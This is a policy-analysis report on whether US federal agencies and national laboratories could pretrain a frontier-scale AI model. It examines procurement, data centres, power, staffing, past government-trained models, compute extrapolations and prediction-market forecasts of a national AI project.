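In October 2025 the department began using a different arrangement, in which it hosts a computer that companies provide. Energy Secretary Chris Wright called Lux the first example of "a new commonsense approach to computing partnerships", according to Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility (2025). In the same statement he described Discovery as part of "a competitive procurement process", which implies that Lux did not go through one. According to MeriTalk, the department claimed that partnerships would cut the time to build a supercomputer from years to months.

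Lux partly supports this. When it was announced, FedScoop reported that it would arrive in early 2026, at "record speeds". It opened in November, most of a year late but still within one generation of chips. In exchange, AMD got half of the machine's time, which is now for sale, according to TechRadar.

The deal with Nvidia and Oracle at Argonne is much larger and much less settled. UChicago News' *Department of Energy announces partnership with Argonne, NVIDIA and Oracle* reported in October 2025 that construction for Equinox would begin immediately, but Argonne has not yet announced that Equinox is open.

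The original announcement of Solstice promised "industry investments and use cases" but gave no amounts (Nvidia, 2025). The administration also planned to spend some public money. According to the American Institute of Physics, the $1.2 billion that both chambers refused to give the department's AI and quantum office was meant to support Lux, Equinox and Solstice.

In July 2026, Argonne sought $6 billion from private investors, about five times the annual budget of the department's computing research programme, which pays for the science laboratories' largest machines. The House bill would give that programme $1.18 billion for fiscal 2027, according to Hill Heat's *Overview of the Department of Energy's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026). Argonne could hardly have bought a machine of this size from that budget.

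Nobody has said who will own the Argonne system. Nvidia has agreed to supply the chips, but that could mean selling them, lending them or giving them in exchange for computing time. Smith reports that Argonne also wants a long-term partner to integrate the system or finance the infrastructure. Oracle seemed to have that job in 2025, but neither Smith nor Washington Technology mentions Oracle in describing the July request. Oracle may have a smaller role now, or Argonne may want more partners. Investors who put up $6 billion will probably insist on owning the chips or having a claim to the income from them.

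There is no public record of a competition before the October 2025 announcement. The July request is market research, which Argonne could follow with a competition or private negotiations. A competition would take longer but might get the laboratory better terms, including the right to reserve a large block of chips for one job.

The partnership has therefore sped up the announcement more than the delivery of the machine. If Solstice opens in late 2028, it will have taken about as long as Discovery, which the department bought through a competition. Nvidia expects to introduce the successor to Vera Rubin the same year.

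### Other transactions and cloud contracts

Congress lets the Pentagon develop prototypes through "other transaction agreements", which are exempt from most federal purchasing rules, so officials can negotiate terms much as a private buyer would. If they chose the supplier through a competition and the prototype works, they can give that supplier a production contract without a second competition. Losing bidders also have fewer grounds to challenge the choice. The Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, aims to sign such agreements within 60 to 90 days.

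The Pentagon's chief digital and AI office used a prototype "other transaction" agreement for its June 2025 deal with OpenAI. The deal was worth up to $200 million, but the office committed just under $2 million when it signed. Such an agreement lets officials start quickly, stop a project that disappoints and spend more on one that succeeds. A training run could plausibly count as a prototype. But these agreements usually produce a company's prototype, so to get a government-trained model, the Pentagon would have to use one to buy chips and technical help while its own staff ran the training.

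The Energy Department also has other transaction authority but has used it far less. That authority might suit an arrangement like Argonne's, in which both sides contribute money and neither is a conventional buyer or seller.

Cloud contracts take years to set up, but agencies can order from them quickly once they are in place. In 2017 the Pentagon began planning a single contract worth up to $10 billion. It chose Microsoft in October 2019, Amazon sued, and officials cancelled the contract, still little used, in July 2021. In December 2022 they replaced it with a contract worth up to $9 billion, shared by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. Military offices can now use it to order services for unclassified, secret and top-secret work. The CIA signed a similar contract with five companies in 2020.

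An order under an existing contract can take weeks or months, well within a chip generation. The supplier also replaces old chips, so the agency doesn't have to buy new ones every two years. But the agency must pay for the service out of the current year's budget. An unclassified training run would face the fewest obstacles because it could use an ordinary commercial data centre.

### Companies' data centres on federal land

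Both departments are offering companies land for data centres. This could put very large AI computers on government property within a few years, but the government would not own them.

In 2025 the Energy Department asked developers for ideas for building data centres on its land. Its list of possible sites included Argonne, Brookhaven, Idaho National Laboratory and two former uranium enrichment plants, at Paducah in Kentucky and Portsmouth in Ohio. The department expected to grant companies either a long-term ground lease or an easement (a right to use land for a particular purpose). The companies would build, run and eventually dismantle the data centres. In July 2025 the department chose Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge, Paducah and Savannah River in South Carolina as the first sites to offer.

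In March 2026 the Army conditionally selected the investment firm Carlyle to develop a data centre on about 1,384 acres at Fort Bliss in Texas, and the data-centre operator CyrusOne to develop one on about 1,201 acres at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah. The companies will finance, build, operate and maintain the centres, according to the U.S. Army's *Army reaches conditional agreement with private industry for hyperscaled data centers* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Army Taps Private Capital to Build Data Centers on Its Bases* (2026) reported that the leases will last 50 years and that each company expects to invest billions of dollars.

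As landlord, the government can use the computing only if the lease provides for it. The Army would rather take its rent "in kind" than in cash, according to CoStar, and the payment could be new infrastructure on the base, electricity or access to computing. Taking rent as computing is the most promising way for the government to use its land for a training run of its own, but the Army has not published how much computing it would get.

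The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that the Army wants about 100 megawatts of computing running at Fort Bliss in 2027. That would support the equivalent of about 120,000 H100s, at the ratio of chips to power that Epoch AI estimates for OpenAI's Abilene site. The smallest frontier-scale run would use about 15% of that capacity for 90 days.

Rent alone probably wouldn't cover the training run. The run would cost about $49 million, or roughly $35,000 for each acre at Fort Bliss, which is more than a year's rent for desert land. The Army could ask for more because it is also offering a guarded site and perhaps a quicker start, or it could put several years' rent toward one run. In practice, a base commander might prefer to receive electricity instead.

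### Power and secure buildings

Power is a serious limit for large sites. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, says a new transmission line takes an average of 10 years to build. It says companies are generating their own electricity on site to avoid the wait, but the largest maker of gas turbines was reportedly sold out beyond 2030.

IFP wants the government to set up "Special Compute Zones" with room for clusters of at least 5 gigawatts, partly on federal land, where local authorities have less control. The government would help with permits and financing. In return, companies would have to protect their models from foreign spies, but even this ambitious plan would not give the public a share of the chips.

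Federal ownership doesn't remove local opposition either. In May 2026 Veronica Escobar, who represents El Paso in Congress, wrote to the Army Secretary to pass on residents' concerns about the Fort Bliss project's size, location, environmental effects, demands on infrastructure and security (Escobar, 2026). Two other large data centres are planned nearby, one of them for OpenAI, so all three will draw on the region's power and water.

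A government training run could be much smaller than any of these projects. Solstice would need about 200 megawatts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and partners to build seven AI supercomputers for the U.S. gov't*. The smallest frontier-scale run needs between 14 and 23 megawatts for its chips, and several laboratories already supply that much to a single machine. Lockwood remarks that 50 megawatts sounds big to government but not to industry. That would be enough for a first run.

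Any site takes longer to prepare if it will handle classified work. Officials must approve the building before anyone can process classified data there. They check the walls, doors, alarms and cabling, and sometimes the shielding against radio signals that could leak information. For the most sensitive rooms, they also control who does the construction and where the materials come from. Other officials then approve the computer system and its software. This second approval can take many months and may need repeating after a major change.

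An agency can save time by planning for security approval before construction starts. It may not be able to convert a commercial data centre at a reasonable price, particularly if other customers share the building. The centres at Fort Bliss and Dugway will be commercial, so being on a military base won't by itself make them fit for secret data. The weapons laboratories have a large advantage because they already run supercomputers in approved buildings.

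### Pay, clearances and departures

Most federal employees on the standard pay scale can earn no more than about $197,000 a year in 2026. Agencies can pay a small number of experts more under special authorities. In December 2025 the federal personnel office launched the US Tech Force, which aims to hire about 1,000 technologists for two-year terms at salaries of roughly $150,000 to $200,000.

OpenAI's stock awards alone averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025, according to press reports. Fifty engineers at that rate would cost $75 million a year, more than the computing for the smallest frontier-scale run. Some people would accept much less pay to do public service or work they can't do elsewhere. A two-year term could appeal to someone who had already made money at an AI company, although two years is short for a programme that has to buy its own machines.

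The federal pay scale doesn't apply to the contractors that run the national laboratories. The Energy Department reimburses the salaries they pay, up to a legal limit of well over $600,000 per employee. Laboratories generally pay far less, and they can't offer stock. They can therefore compete with universities and ordinary technology companies for good computational scientists, but probably not with OpenAI for the people who led its largest training runs.

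Lockwood thinks the laboratories should accept that staff will leave for industry and plan for it. They already attach temporary postdoctoral programmes to large new machines, and he proposes extending this practice. He also suggests sabbaticals and joint appointments, so that company engineers could work at a laboratory without giving up their company careers. He considers work-life balance a poor selling point, since ambitious people work long hours anywhere and many technology companies offer it too. Swings in government budgets make all of this harder.

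Fierce Network's *Here's why the US DoE is a hotbed of AI activity* gives a more favourable account of the staff at the Department of Energy's laboratories. Kyle Lamb, a former Los Alamos engineer, says the laboratories have "plenty of people" whose job is to work through the details of very large systems. Suppliers use the laboratories as a "proving ground" before selling to companies. Lamb now works for VAST Data, which sells storage to the laboratories, so he has a reason to praise them, but their record of getting difficult machines to work supports his claim.

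Security rules further limit whom agencies can hire. Normally only US citizens can hold a security clearance, and getting a top-secret one often takes six months or more. Most civil service jobs also require citizenship. American AI research depends heavily on immigrants. MacroPolo, a research group, found that among leading AI researchers at American institutions in 2022, slightly more had earned their first degree in China than in the United States. Some immigrant researchers have since become citizens, but many couldn't join a classified project.

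A science laboratory can hire foreign nationals for unclassified work after a security review. The three weapons laboratories are more restricted, because a law has barred most citizens of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from the laboratories' non-public areas since April 2025.

The evidence on departures since 2025 is clearest for the Pentagon. Nearly all the staff of the Defense Digital Service, a small team of technologists within the Pentagon's AI office, resigned in spring 2025. Press reports say roughly 3,500 Energy Department employees accepted offers to resign that year, but the offers went to federal staff, not to the laboratories' contractor employees. The departures may still have affected the laboratories by leaving fewer federal officials to approve purchases and projects. There is no public count of how many AI specialists the laboratories themselves have lost.

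### What public bodies have trained

A finished model is the best evidence of competence. The table gives each model's estimated training compute, based on its number of weights and training tokens, and compares it with the smallest frontier-scale run, 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

| Model | Who trained it | Weights | Tokens | Approximate compute (FLOP) | Share of the smallest frontier-scale run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
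| Frontier speed test, 2023 | Oak Ridge | 1 trillion | Only enough to measure speed | Not a completed training | None |
| FORGE, 2023 | Oak Ridge | Up to 26 billion | 257 billion | Up to 4 × 10^22 | 0.1% |
| AuroraGPT | Argonne | 7 billion | About 2 trillion | 8 × 10^22 | 0.2% |
| NIPRGPT and CamoGPT | Outside developers | Not published | Not published | No known military pretraining | None |
| Apertus, 2025 | Swiss public universities | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6 × 10^24 | 13% |

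In 2023, Oak Ridge researchers tested how best to divide a trillion-weight model among Frontier's AMD chips. They ran the training software on about 3,000 chips to measure its speed, but did not train the model to completion. They achieved 32% of the chips' peak speed, within the range that companies usually reach.

By a common rule of thumb, a conventional model of that size needs at least 20 trillion tokens and 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP to train fully. That would have taken the chips in the test about a decade, and the whole of Frontier about ten months. Readers therefore can't tell how much computation a model's training took from its parameter count alone; they also need the number of tokens. The same is true of the three-trillion-parameter models that Tom's Hardware expects researchers to build on Solstice and Equinox.

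Early descriptions of AuroraGPT in 2023 mentioned a scientific model with a trillion weights. The project has since become a series of research models, and its staff have described pretraining one with 7 billion weights on about 2 trillion tokens. The government trained that model, but used only about one six-hundredth of the compute of the smallest frontier-scale run.

Argonne has shown more with a weather model, AERIS. In 2025 its researchers trained versions with up to 80 billion weights and sustained about 10^19 operations per second with nearly all of Aurora working on one model. At that speed, Aurora would reach 5 × 10^25 FLOP in less than two months. However, the researchers sustained it only for a performance measurement, not for months, and a weather model learns from measurements and simulations rather than text.

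The military chatbots are weaker evidence. NIPRGPT and the Army's CamoGPT gave staff access to existing open-weight models on military networks, and neither service is known to have pretrained the models behind them. Their engineers learned to host models and serve many users, which is useful but doesn't teach them to rescue a training run that starts to fail several weeks in.

Apertus is the strongest example from a public institution. Two federal universities, in Zurich and Lausanne, trained it with the Swiss national supercomputing centre and released it in September 2025. They used up to 4,096 Nvidia chips on a publicly owned machine, and estimated that a training run under stable conditions would take about 90 days. An American laboratory could copy much of their work because they published the weights, the code and the methods for preparing the data, which covers more than 1,000 languages.

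No government laboratory or public university is publicly known to have completed a training run in 2026 larger than Apertus's, though some developers don't publish enough to tell. Saudi Aramco's model is larger than Apertus, and Genesis-Science-1 may be too, but both are company projects.

Apertus used about an eightieth of the compute of Grok 4, and AuroraGPT about a six-thousandth. A lack of machines explains only part of the gap. At the speed Oak Ridge measured in 2023, Frontier could have matched Apertus's training compute in 16 days. The Swiss trained Apertus on chips with a combined peak speed less than a third of Frontier's. So American laboratories could have trained a model with about 75 times the compute of AuroraGPT on hardware they already had.

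Computing capacity matters more for the largest models. Oak Ridge's Frontier supercomputer would need more than three years to match Grok 4's training run, and Livermore's El Capitan would need about a year. Neither laboratory could have kept up with xAI in 2025, however skilled its staff.

Between those two levels, the main obstacles seem to be priority and experience. No laboratory director has given one language-model team most of a large machine for several months, so no team has been able to learn what goes wrong. The researchers can divide a model among thousands of chips and run it at a reasonable speed. They have less practice at assembling 15 trillion tokens of good data, recovering from weeks of hardware failures and turning the result into a model that people want to use. The Swiss universities also had never trained a model of that size before they trained Apertus.

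## How forecasters estimate the timing

Forecasts of when the government will "have" frontier-scale computing power often merge three dates that could be years apart: when it owns or controls enough chips, when it can give enough of them to one team for months, and when that team finishes a training run.

If Grok 4 is the benchmark, the government already owns enough chips in El Capitan, but no agency is publicly known to have reserved that much of a machine for one language model. The completion date is the hardest to estimate because private runs keep growing while the team works. Suppose a laboratory planned a run a tenth the size of the largest, then spent six months on trials and three on the main run. If the largest run grew fivefold a year, it would be 3.3 times as large by the end, and the laboratory's run would be only a thirty-third of its size.

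Forecasters can extrapolate from the growth of private training runs, adjust official delivery schedules for past delays, compare AI with earlier government projects, or pool people's judgements in panels and markets. The first two methods are most useful for estimating when the chips will be available, while the last two are better for guessing whether officials will decide to use them.

### Extending the compute trend

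The figures in this example are an extrapolation. Start with Grok 4, at 5 × 10^26 FLOP in mid-2025, and let the largest run grow fivefold a year. By mid-2027 it would reach:

5 × 10^26 × 5² ≈ 1.2 × 10^28 FLOP

Solstice, if built with Blackwell chips, could perform about 7 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, which is about 18 times less. The lag is the time the largest private run would take to grow 18-fold, where ln is the natural logarithm:

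ln(18) ÷ ln(5) ≈ 1.8 years

Private companies would have reached 7 × 10^26 in about September 2025, 1.8 years before mid-2027. A delay would not make the Solstice run any bigger, so each year of delay would add a year to the lag, making it 2.8 years if the run finished in mid-2028.

The growth rate hardly affects the lag, because most of the lag is the time since Grok 4. At threefold growth, the largest run of mid-2027 would be 4.5 × 10^27 FLOP, and Solstice would be 1.7 years behind. But the growth rate does affect whether Solstice's run counts as frontier-scale. At threefold growth, the largest run would be 6.4 times the size of Solstice's, close enough for Solstice's to qualify. At fivefold growth, the gap would be too large.

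Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval for annual growth since 2020 is fourfold to sixfold. Across that range, the largest run would be 11 to 26 times the size of Solstice's, and the lag would still round to 1.8 years.

Vera Rubin chips would change the result more, since they could raise a 90-day run to 4.5 × 10^27 FLOP. But Solstice will probably open no sooner than the second half of 2028, so mid-2027 is too early with either chip. The table therefore also includes mid-2029, which leaves some months for preparation.

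| Run finishes | Chips | Annual growth of largest run | Largest run compared with Solstice's | Lag | Frontier-scale? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2027 | Blackwell | Fivefold | 18 times | 1.8 years | No |
| Mid-2027 | Blackwell | Threefold | 6.4 times | 1.7 years | Yes |
| Mid-2027 | Vera Rubin | Fivefold | 2.8 times | 0.6 years | Yes |
| Mid-2027 | Vera Rubin | Threefold | Equal | None | Yes |
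| Mid-2029 | Blackwell | Fivefold | About 450 times | 3.8 years | No |
| Mid-2029 | Blackwell | Threefold | 58 times | 3.7 years | No |
| Mid-2029 | Vera Rubin | Fivefold | 69 times | 2.6 years | No |
| Mid-2029 | Vera Rubin | Threefold | 9 times | 2.0 years | Yes |

By mid-2029, a run on the whole of Solstice would qualify only with the faster chips and slower private growth, and then only just.

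Slower growth is plausible. In an analysis of how long training runs last, Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs. Runs can't keep getting longer forever, and without that third, fivefold growth would fall to about threefold (5^(2/3) ≈ 2.9, on a logarithmic scale) unless developers used more chips to compensate. Epoch AI also expects the leading developers to take a larger share of the world's AI computing power within a few years. After that, their growth would depend more on how fast manufacturers can increase total production.

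No training run of 10^27 FLOP is publicly known, although fivefold annual growth from Grok 4 would have produced one by about December 2025, and threefold growth by February or March 2026. Growth may have slowed, or companies may have stopped publishing the figures. If no run larger than Grok 4's becomes known before Solstice opens, even the Blackwell version could produce the largest publicly known run while being years behind the actual frontier.

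Extrapolating trends can also miss the effect of a single machine. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that the performance of the leading company-owned systems grew 2.7-fold a year from 2019 to March 2025, and that of the leading public systems grew 1.9-fold. El Capitan, the public leader, had 22% of the performance of Colossus, the private leader. Extending both trends from there would have put the public leader at about 13% of the private leader's performance by September 2026. The actual figure was about 3%, because xAI had built a far larger machine and the Energy Department hadn't.

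### Correcting official schedules

A second method starts from the date an agency gives for a new computer and adds the delay similar machines have had. There doesn't seem to be a published average delay for government AI computers, so a forecaster has to work from a few cases.

In October 2025, the Energy Department announced that Lux would open in early 2026, but it opened in November 2026. If "early 2026" meant March, Lux took 13 months instead of five, or 2.6 times as long as planned. Equinox was due within eight months of the same announcement, but no opening had been announced after 13 months, so it has taken at least 1.6 times its planned time. Aurora took about three times as long as planned.

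If Argonne signs with investors for Solstice in March 2027, the planned 18-month schedule would have the first phase open in September 2028. Multiplying the schedule by 1.6 would move the opening to August 2029, and multiplying it by 2.6 would move it to February 2031. But a large project's delay may not be proportional to its planned length. If Solstice were eight months late, as Lux was, it would open in May 2029. Three cases are too few to show which correction is better, and all three were late, so they may make the department's record look worse than it is.

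Argonne's 18-month plan looks ambitious even without a correction. Berg and Ho note that xAI built its Colossus cluster in just over four months, but that people normally consider 16 months very impressive for a similar project. Argonne's plan allows two months more than that, and Argonne also has to satisfy investors, university users and a federal department.

The bigger weakness of delivery schedules is that they end when the computer opens. The Energy Department has published no date for giving one language-model team a large part of any computer, so forecasters have no official date to correct. A classified computer may not have a public schedule.

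### Comparing AI with earlier projects

Past cases can at least show how often government leads the development of an important technology. *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development*, a study by Anderson-Samways and Delaney for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, collected 35 American innovations. It counted a project as government-led if officials decided when to start and stop development and then acquired the result.

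The cases fall into five overlapping groups. Government led 78% of megaprojects, defined as those costing more than 0.1% of GDP, and 63% of ambitious scientific technologies. It led 57% of technologies with both helpful and harmful uses and 40% of technologies that spread across the whole economy, but only 23% of past AI systems.

Advanced AI arguably belongs in all five groups, so the estimate depends heavily on how a forecaster weights them. With equal weights, the study's statistical tool gives a 59% chance that government will lead, with a 90% interval of 21% to 88%. Relying only on the record of AI itself gives 23%. Classifying the cases also takes judgement. The Wright brothers built their aircraft privately, but military orders dominated American aircraft production by the Second World War, so the aeroplane could count as either privately led or government-led.

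These percentages don't give a date, so people usually estimate one from the Manhattan Project and Apollo. The full bomb programme took about three and a half years to reach its first test, in July 1945. Apollo took just over eight years from President Kennedy's speech to the first Moon landing. A project that began in February 2028 would finish in autumn 2031 at the bomb programme's pace and in spring 2036 at Apollo's.

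The precedent a forecaster chooses affects what sort of project they expect. An article in Lawfare, a national security publication, argues that the Manhattan Project was too narrow to copy and that Apollo, a broader national effort, is the better model. This is policy advice, but it could easily affect a forecast, because someone imagining a secret weapons programme will look for a sudden start at a military site, while someone imagining Apollo will look for several years of growing budgets.

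Neither project is a close match for a single training run, because both had to do something nobody had done before, while several companies have already trained large models. A laboratory with a machine and a team ready could train one much faster than either precedent suggests.

### What a panel of eleven thought

After collecting their historical cases, Anderson-Samways and Delaney held a three-hour online workshop with six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy. The experts' past employers included the Pentagon, the CIA, a national laboratory and two AI companies.

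The panel considered a system that would make research on AI algorithms ten times faster. Assuming the system first appeared in the United States by the end of 2035, the panel gave an average chance of 34% that a government-led project had built and acquired it. The 90% interval was 11% to 61%. The experts averaged 40% and the professional forecasters 28%.

Participants divided the 34% among five kinds of project:

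| Project | Average probability |
|---|---|
| Government coordinates several laboratories or companies | 14% |
| One company builds the system under a voluntary contract | 9% |
| A government laboratory builds it from start to finish | 4% |
| Government takes over a company's project partway through | 4% |
| Government legally compels one company to build it | 3% |

The 4% for a government laboratory is the closest figure to a forecast of the government training a model itself. Four participants thought such laboratories were too far behind in computing and talent to catch up in time. The definition included contractor-run laboratories, such as Livermore. It would also cover a company nationalised before the final project began, so the 4% includes some cases in which the staff and methods would come from industry.

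But the 4% is the chance that a national laboratory will build a very advanced system before anyone else does, not the chance that it will complete a frontier-scale run. A run a tenth the size of the largest probably wouldn't produce such a system first, so one could easily happen without affecting the answer to the panel's question.

Participants gave a 46% chance that the military or an intelligence agency would control a government-led project. Four reasoned that national security would be the project's main motive, and three cited the Pentagon's budget and the wider political support for its spending. One participant who favoured a civilian agency cited the Energy Department's computers and its experience with partnerships, and another thought military control might keep out foreign researchers. The historical cases implied a 77% chance of military or intelligence control, but Anderson-Samways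 and Delaney had not calculated that figure in time to show it to participants.

Eight of the 11 workshop participants raised their overall estimate after seeing the historical cases, but usually only slightly, and their first answers closely predicted their last. With so few people, one answer can noticeably change a small average. If one participant had put the chance for a government laboratory 22 points higher, the average would have risen from 4% to 6%.

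### Public questions about a national project

Forecasting websites can collect estimates from many more people. On Metaculus, users submit probabilities and the site combines them. On Manifold, users mostly bet play money, and the price of a "yes" share serves as the probability. Kalshi is a real-money exchange.

The oldest relevant question is Anthony's *When (if ever) will a Manhattan/Apollo project toward AGI be launched?* (2020), on Metaculus. It concerns the launch of a project, which could come years before the government trains anything. In October 2026 the median answer was 19 February 2028, and forecasters put a quarter of their probability before 10 July 2026. That date had already passed and the question was still open, so some forecasters had probably not updated their answers for a long time.

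Metaculus also asks whether the group that develops the first AGI will be "part of a government project". The question's title doesn't specify the American government, so a Chinese state project might count too. The community's forecast is 11%, well below the panel's 34%, but the panel's figure included company contracts, which many people wouldn't call government projects. It would have been 25% without them.

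Manifold's *"Manhattan Project" for AGI before 2029?* turns Aschenbrenner's prediction into a bet. It resolves "yes" only if a US government project meets all three of these conditions:

- At least 200 researchers from its core AGI team move to a secure location.
- The project is "primarily in the domain of national security".
- It spends a trillion dollars on computing before the market closes.

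Traders gave this a 35% chance in January 2025. That now looks far too high because of the spending condition alone, which would require the government to spend more on one project in about two years than the four big technology companies together planned to invest in 2026. One trader also pointed out that a secret project could make a "no" result hard to trust.

A looser market, Manifold's *US or China has created a public AI "Manhattan Project"*, requires a single government AI project worth at least $10 billion. Nationalising a company worth more than that, or forcing several smaller ones to merge, would also count. Congress might cause the market to resolve to "yes" by funding the AI Arsenal, even if the Pentagon used the chips only to run companies' models.

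Manifold's *U.S. Congress approves funding for Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* set a higher threshold of $50 billion to $100 billion or more by 30 June 2025. Its 11 traders put the chance at 4% that April, and Congress approved no such funding. The Pentagon later requested $46 billion, which would have been just under the $50 billion minimum.

### Bets on nationalisation

Other markets concern a government takeover of a company. Manifold's *America Nationalizes Major AI org before 2029* resolves yes only if the federal government assumes "ownership or control" of a major AI laboratory. Manifold's *Will the US government take control of OpenAI or its major technologies before 2030?* resolves yes only if the government has direct managerial authority over the company or its most important models. That control must be dominant but need not be complete. The probability in the OpenAI market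 rose 15 points when Aschenbrenner published his essays, although the government had done nothing new.

A market on Kalshi resolves "yes" if the government takes "operational control of any private AI company or project" before 2030. Its price implied a 37% chance in March 2026, according to the price-tracking site PredictMarketCap, and 40% by June, according to Octagon AI, which analyses such markets. The price had dropped nine points on 16 April and recovered two days later, with no known cause. Traders had exchanged only 419 contracts in total, which would cost about $170 at 40 cents each, so one person with a modest sum could have moved the price.

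| Question | Site | Participants | Value | Earlier value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch of a Manhattan or Apollo project toward AGI | Metaculus | 91 | February 2028 (October 2026) | November 2027 (October 2025), May 2028 (December 2024) |
| First AGI comes from a government project | Metaculus | 97 | 11% (October 2026) | 11.2% (October 2025) |
| US "Manhattan Project" for AGI before 2029 | Manifold | 42 | 35% (January 2025) | 40% (December 2024) |
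| Public US or Chinese AI "Manhattan Project" by 2028 | Manifold | 7 | 59% (April 2026) | 54% (April 2025) |
| US takes over a major AI laboratory before 2029 | Manifold | 9 | 23% (September 2025) | None published |
| US takes control of OpenAI or its technologies before 2030 | Manifold | 67 | 37% (November 2024) | 15 points lower before Aschenbrenner's essays |
| US takes operational control of an AI company or project before 2030 | Kalshi | 419 contracts | 40% (June 2026) | 37% (March 2026) |

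Several of these forecasts are more than a year old and predate the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. Some questions also have very few forecasters. Metaculus' *Will any of these AI companies be nationalized before Jan 1st 2030?* showed a 40% chance of "hard" nationalisation, which involves federal majority ownership, but only two people had answered.

Even busy markets can be badly wrong. The Daily Upside's *Midterms to Subject Prediction Markets to Reputational Stress Test* (2026) lists several recent misses, including a Wisconsin candidate who lost her primary after traders gave her a 95% chance of winning. A few misses don't prove that prices are unreliable, since one in 20 candidates with a 95% chance should lose. But those markets had a known election date, plenty of traders and a clear result, all of which a market on nationalisation lacks. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters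 Are Here* reports that Metaculus' professional forecasters are considerably more accurate than its ordinary community, which is a reason to give the panel some weight despite its small size.

### Dates in scenarios

Scenario writers describe one detailed path and put dates on it. In *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, the government has entered a close partnership with the leading American developer by 2027 and controls its key training and deployment decisions, according to Anderson-Samways and Delaney. Aschenbrenner expected some form of government project by 2027 or 2028. In both accounts, the people who train the models come from the companies, so the dates are estimates of when federal control would start, not of when an agency would train a model itself.

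The scenario writers and the panel disagree about the effect of fast progress. In the scenarios, rapid advances alarm officials and lead the government to intervene. Four panel participants thought rapid advances would make a government project less likely, because companies would finish before officials had organised one. Both could be right about different kinds of project. Officials could take control of a company's training run within months, but they couldn't assemble a laboratory team and build a large computer in that time.

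The government's agreement with the companies was still voluntary in December 2026, so their relationship would have to change very quickly for *AI 2027*'s forecast of the partnership to be right.

### A question that would resolve cleanly

None of these questions is about when public employees or national-laboratory staff will pretrain a frontier-scale model. The closest is probably Manifold's *By what year will the first AI lab be nationalized in the US?*, which excludes ordinary contractor relationships but also resolves "yes" if a project created by the US government becomes the country's leading AI laboratory. A government laboratory could complete a frontier-scale run without meeting that condition.

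RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) is a better template for the wording. It covers models trained with at least 10^27 FLOP and published by 31 May 2027. Developers' statements take precedence over Epoch AI's estimates, and the organisers will consult experts if neither is available. In December 2025, forecasters gave a US entity an 81% chance and a non-US entity 55%, which add up to more than 100% because both could succeed. The US figure had risen two points since one forecaster's previous update. However, the question sorts models by country, so a run at Argonne would count the same as one at OpenAI.

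A question can also fail if it depends on a government rule. Metaculus' *Will the US government deem that an AI model has been trained* (2024) stood at 90% when the site annulled it on 20 January 2025, the day President Trump revoked the order that required companies to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP.

A question about a government-trained model could avoid these problems with the following wording:

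**Will a US federal agency or national laboratory finish pretraining an AI model with at least 10^26 FLOP before 1 January 2030?**

1. **Who trains it.** Federal employees or national-laboratory staff must choose the design and run the pretraining. Company engineers may maintain the machine and give advice. If a company is responsible under contract for delivering the model, the answer is "no".
2. **What counts as training.** The run must start from random weights and finish the training the team planned. Fine-tuning, further training of an existing model and speed tests don't count.
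3. **Whose computers.** Government must own the chips or have the sole right to use them for the length of the run.
4. **How to measure it.** The organisers use the training compute that the agency or laboratory publishes. If it publishes none, they use Epoch's central estimate, and if there is no estimate, three named experts calculate one from the chips, duration and utilisation.
5. **Secret runs.** A classified run counts only if the government confirms it publicly by 30 June 2030. Otherwise the organisers treat it as if it had not happened.

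A fixed threshold may not match the frontier in 2029, so the organisers could add a second answer for a run at least a tenth the size of the largest in Epoch's database on the day pretraining ended. A third answer would record who did the training: an Energy Department science laboratory, an NNSA laboratory, the Pentagon, an intelligence agency or another agency.

Forecasters could add a companion question on whether any agency or laboratory will publicly award one pretraining project at least 39 million H100-hours, or the equivalent on other chips, for use within six months. That is about what 18,000 H100s would provide in 90 days. The award would have to come before the run, so this question could resolve months or years earlier.
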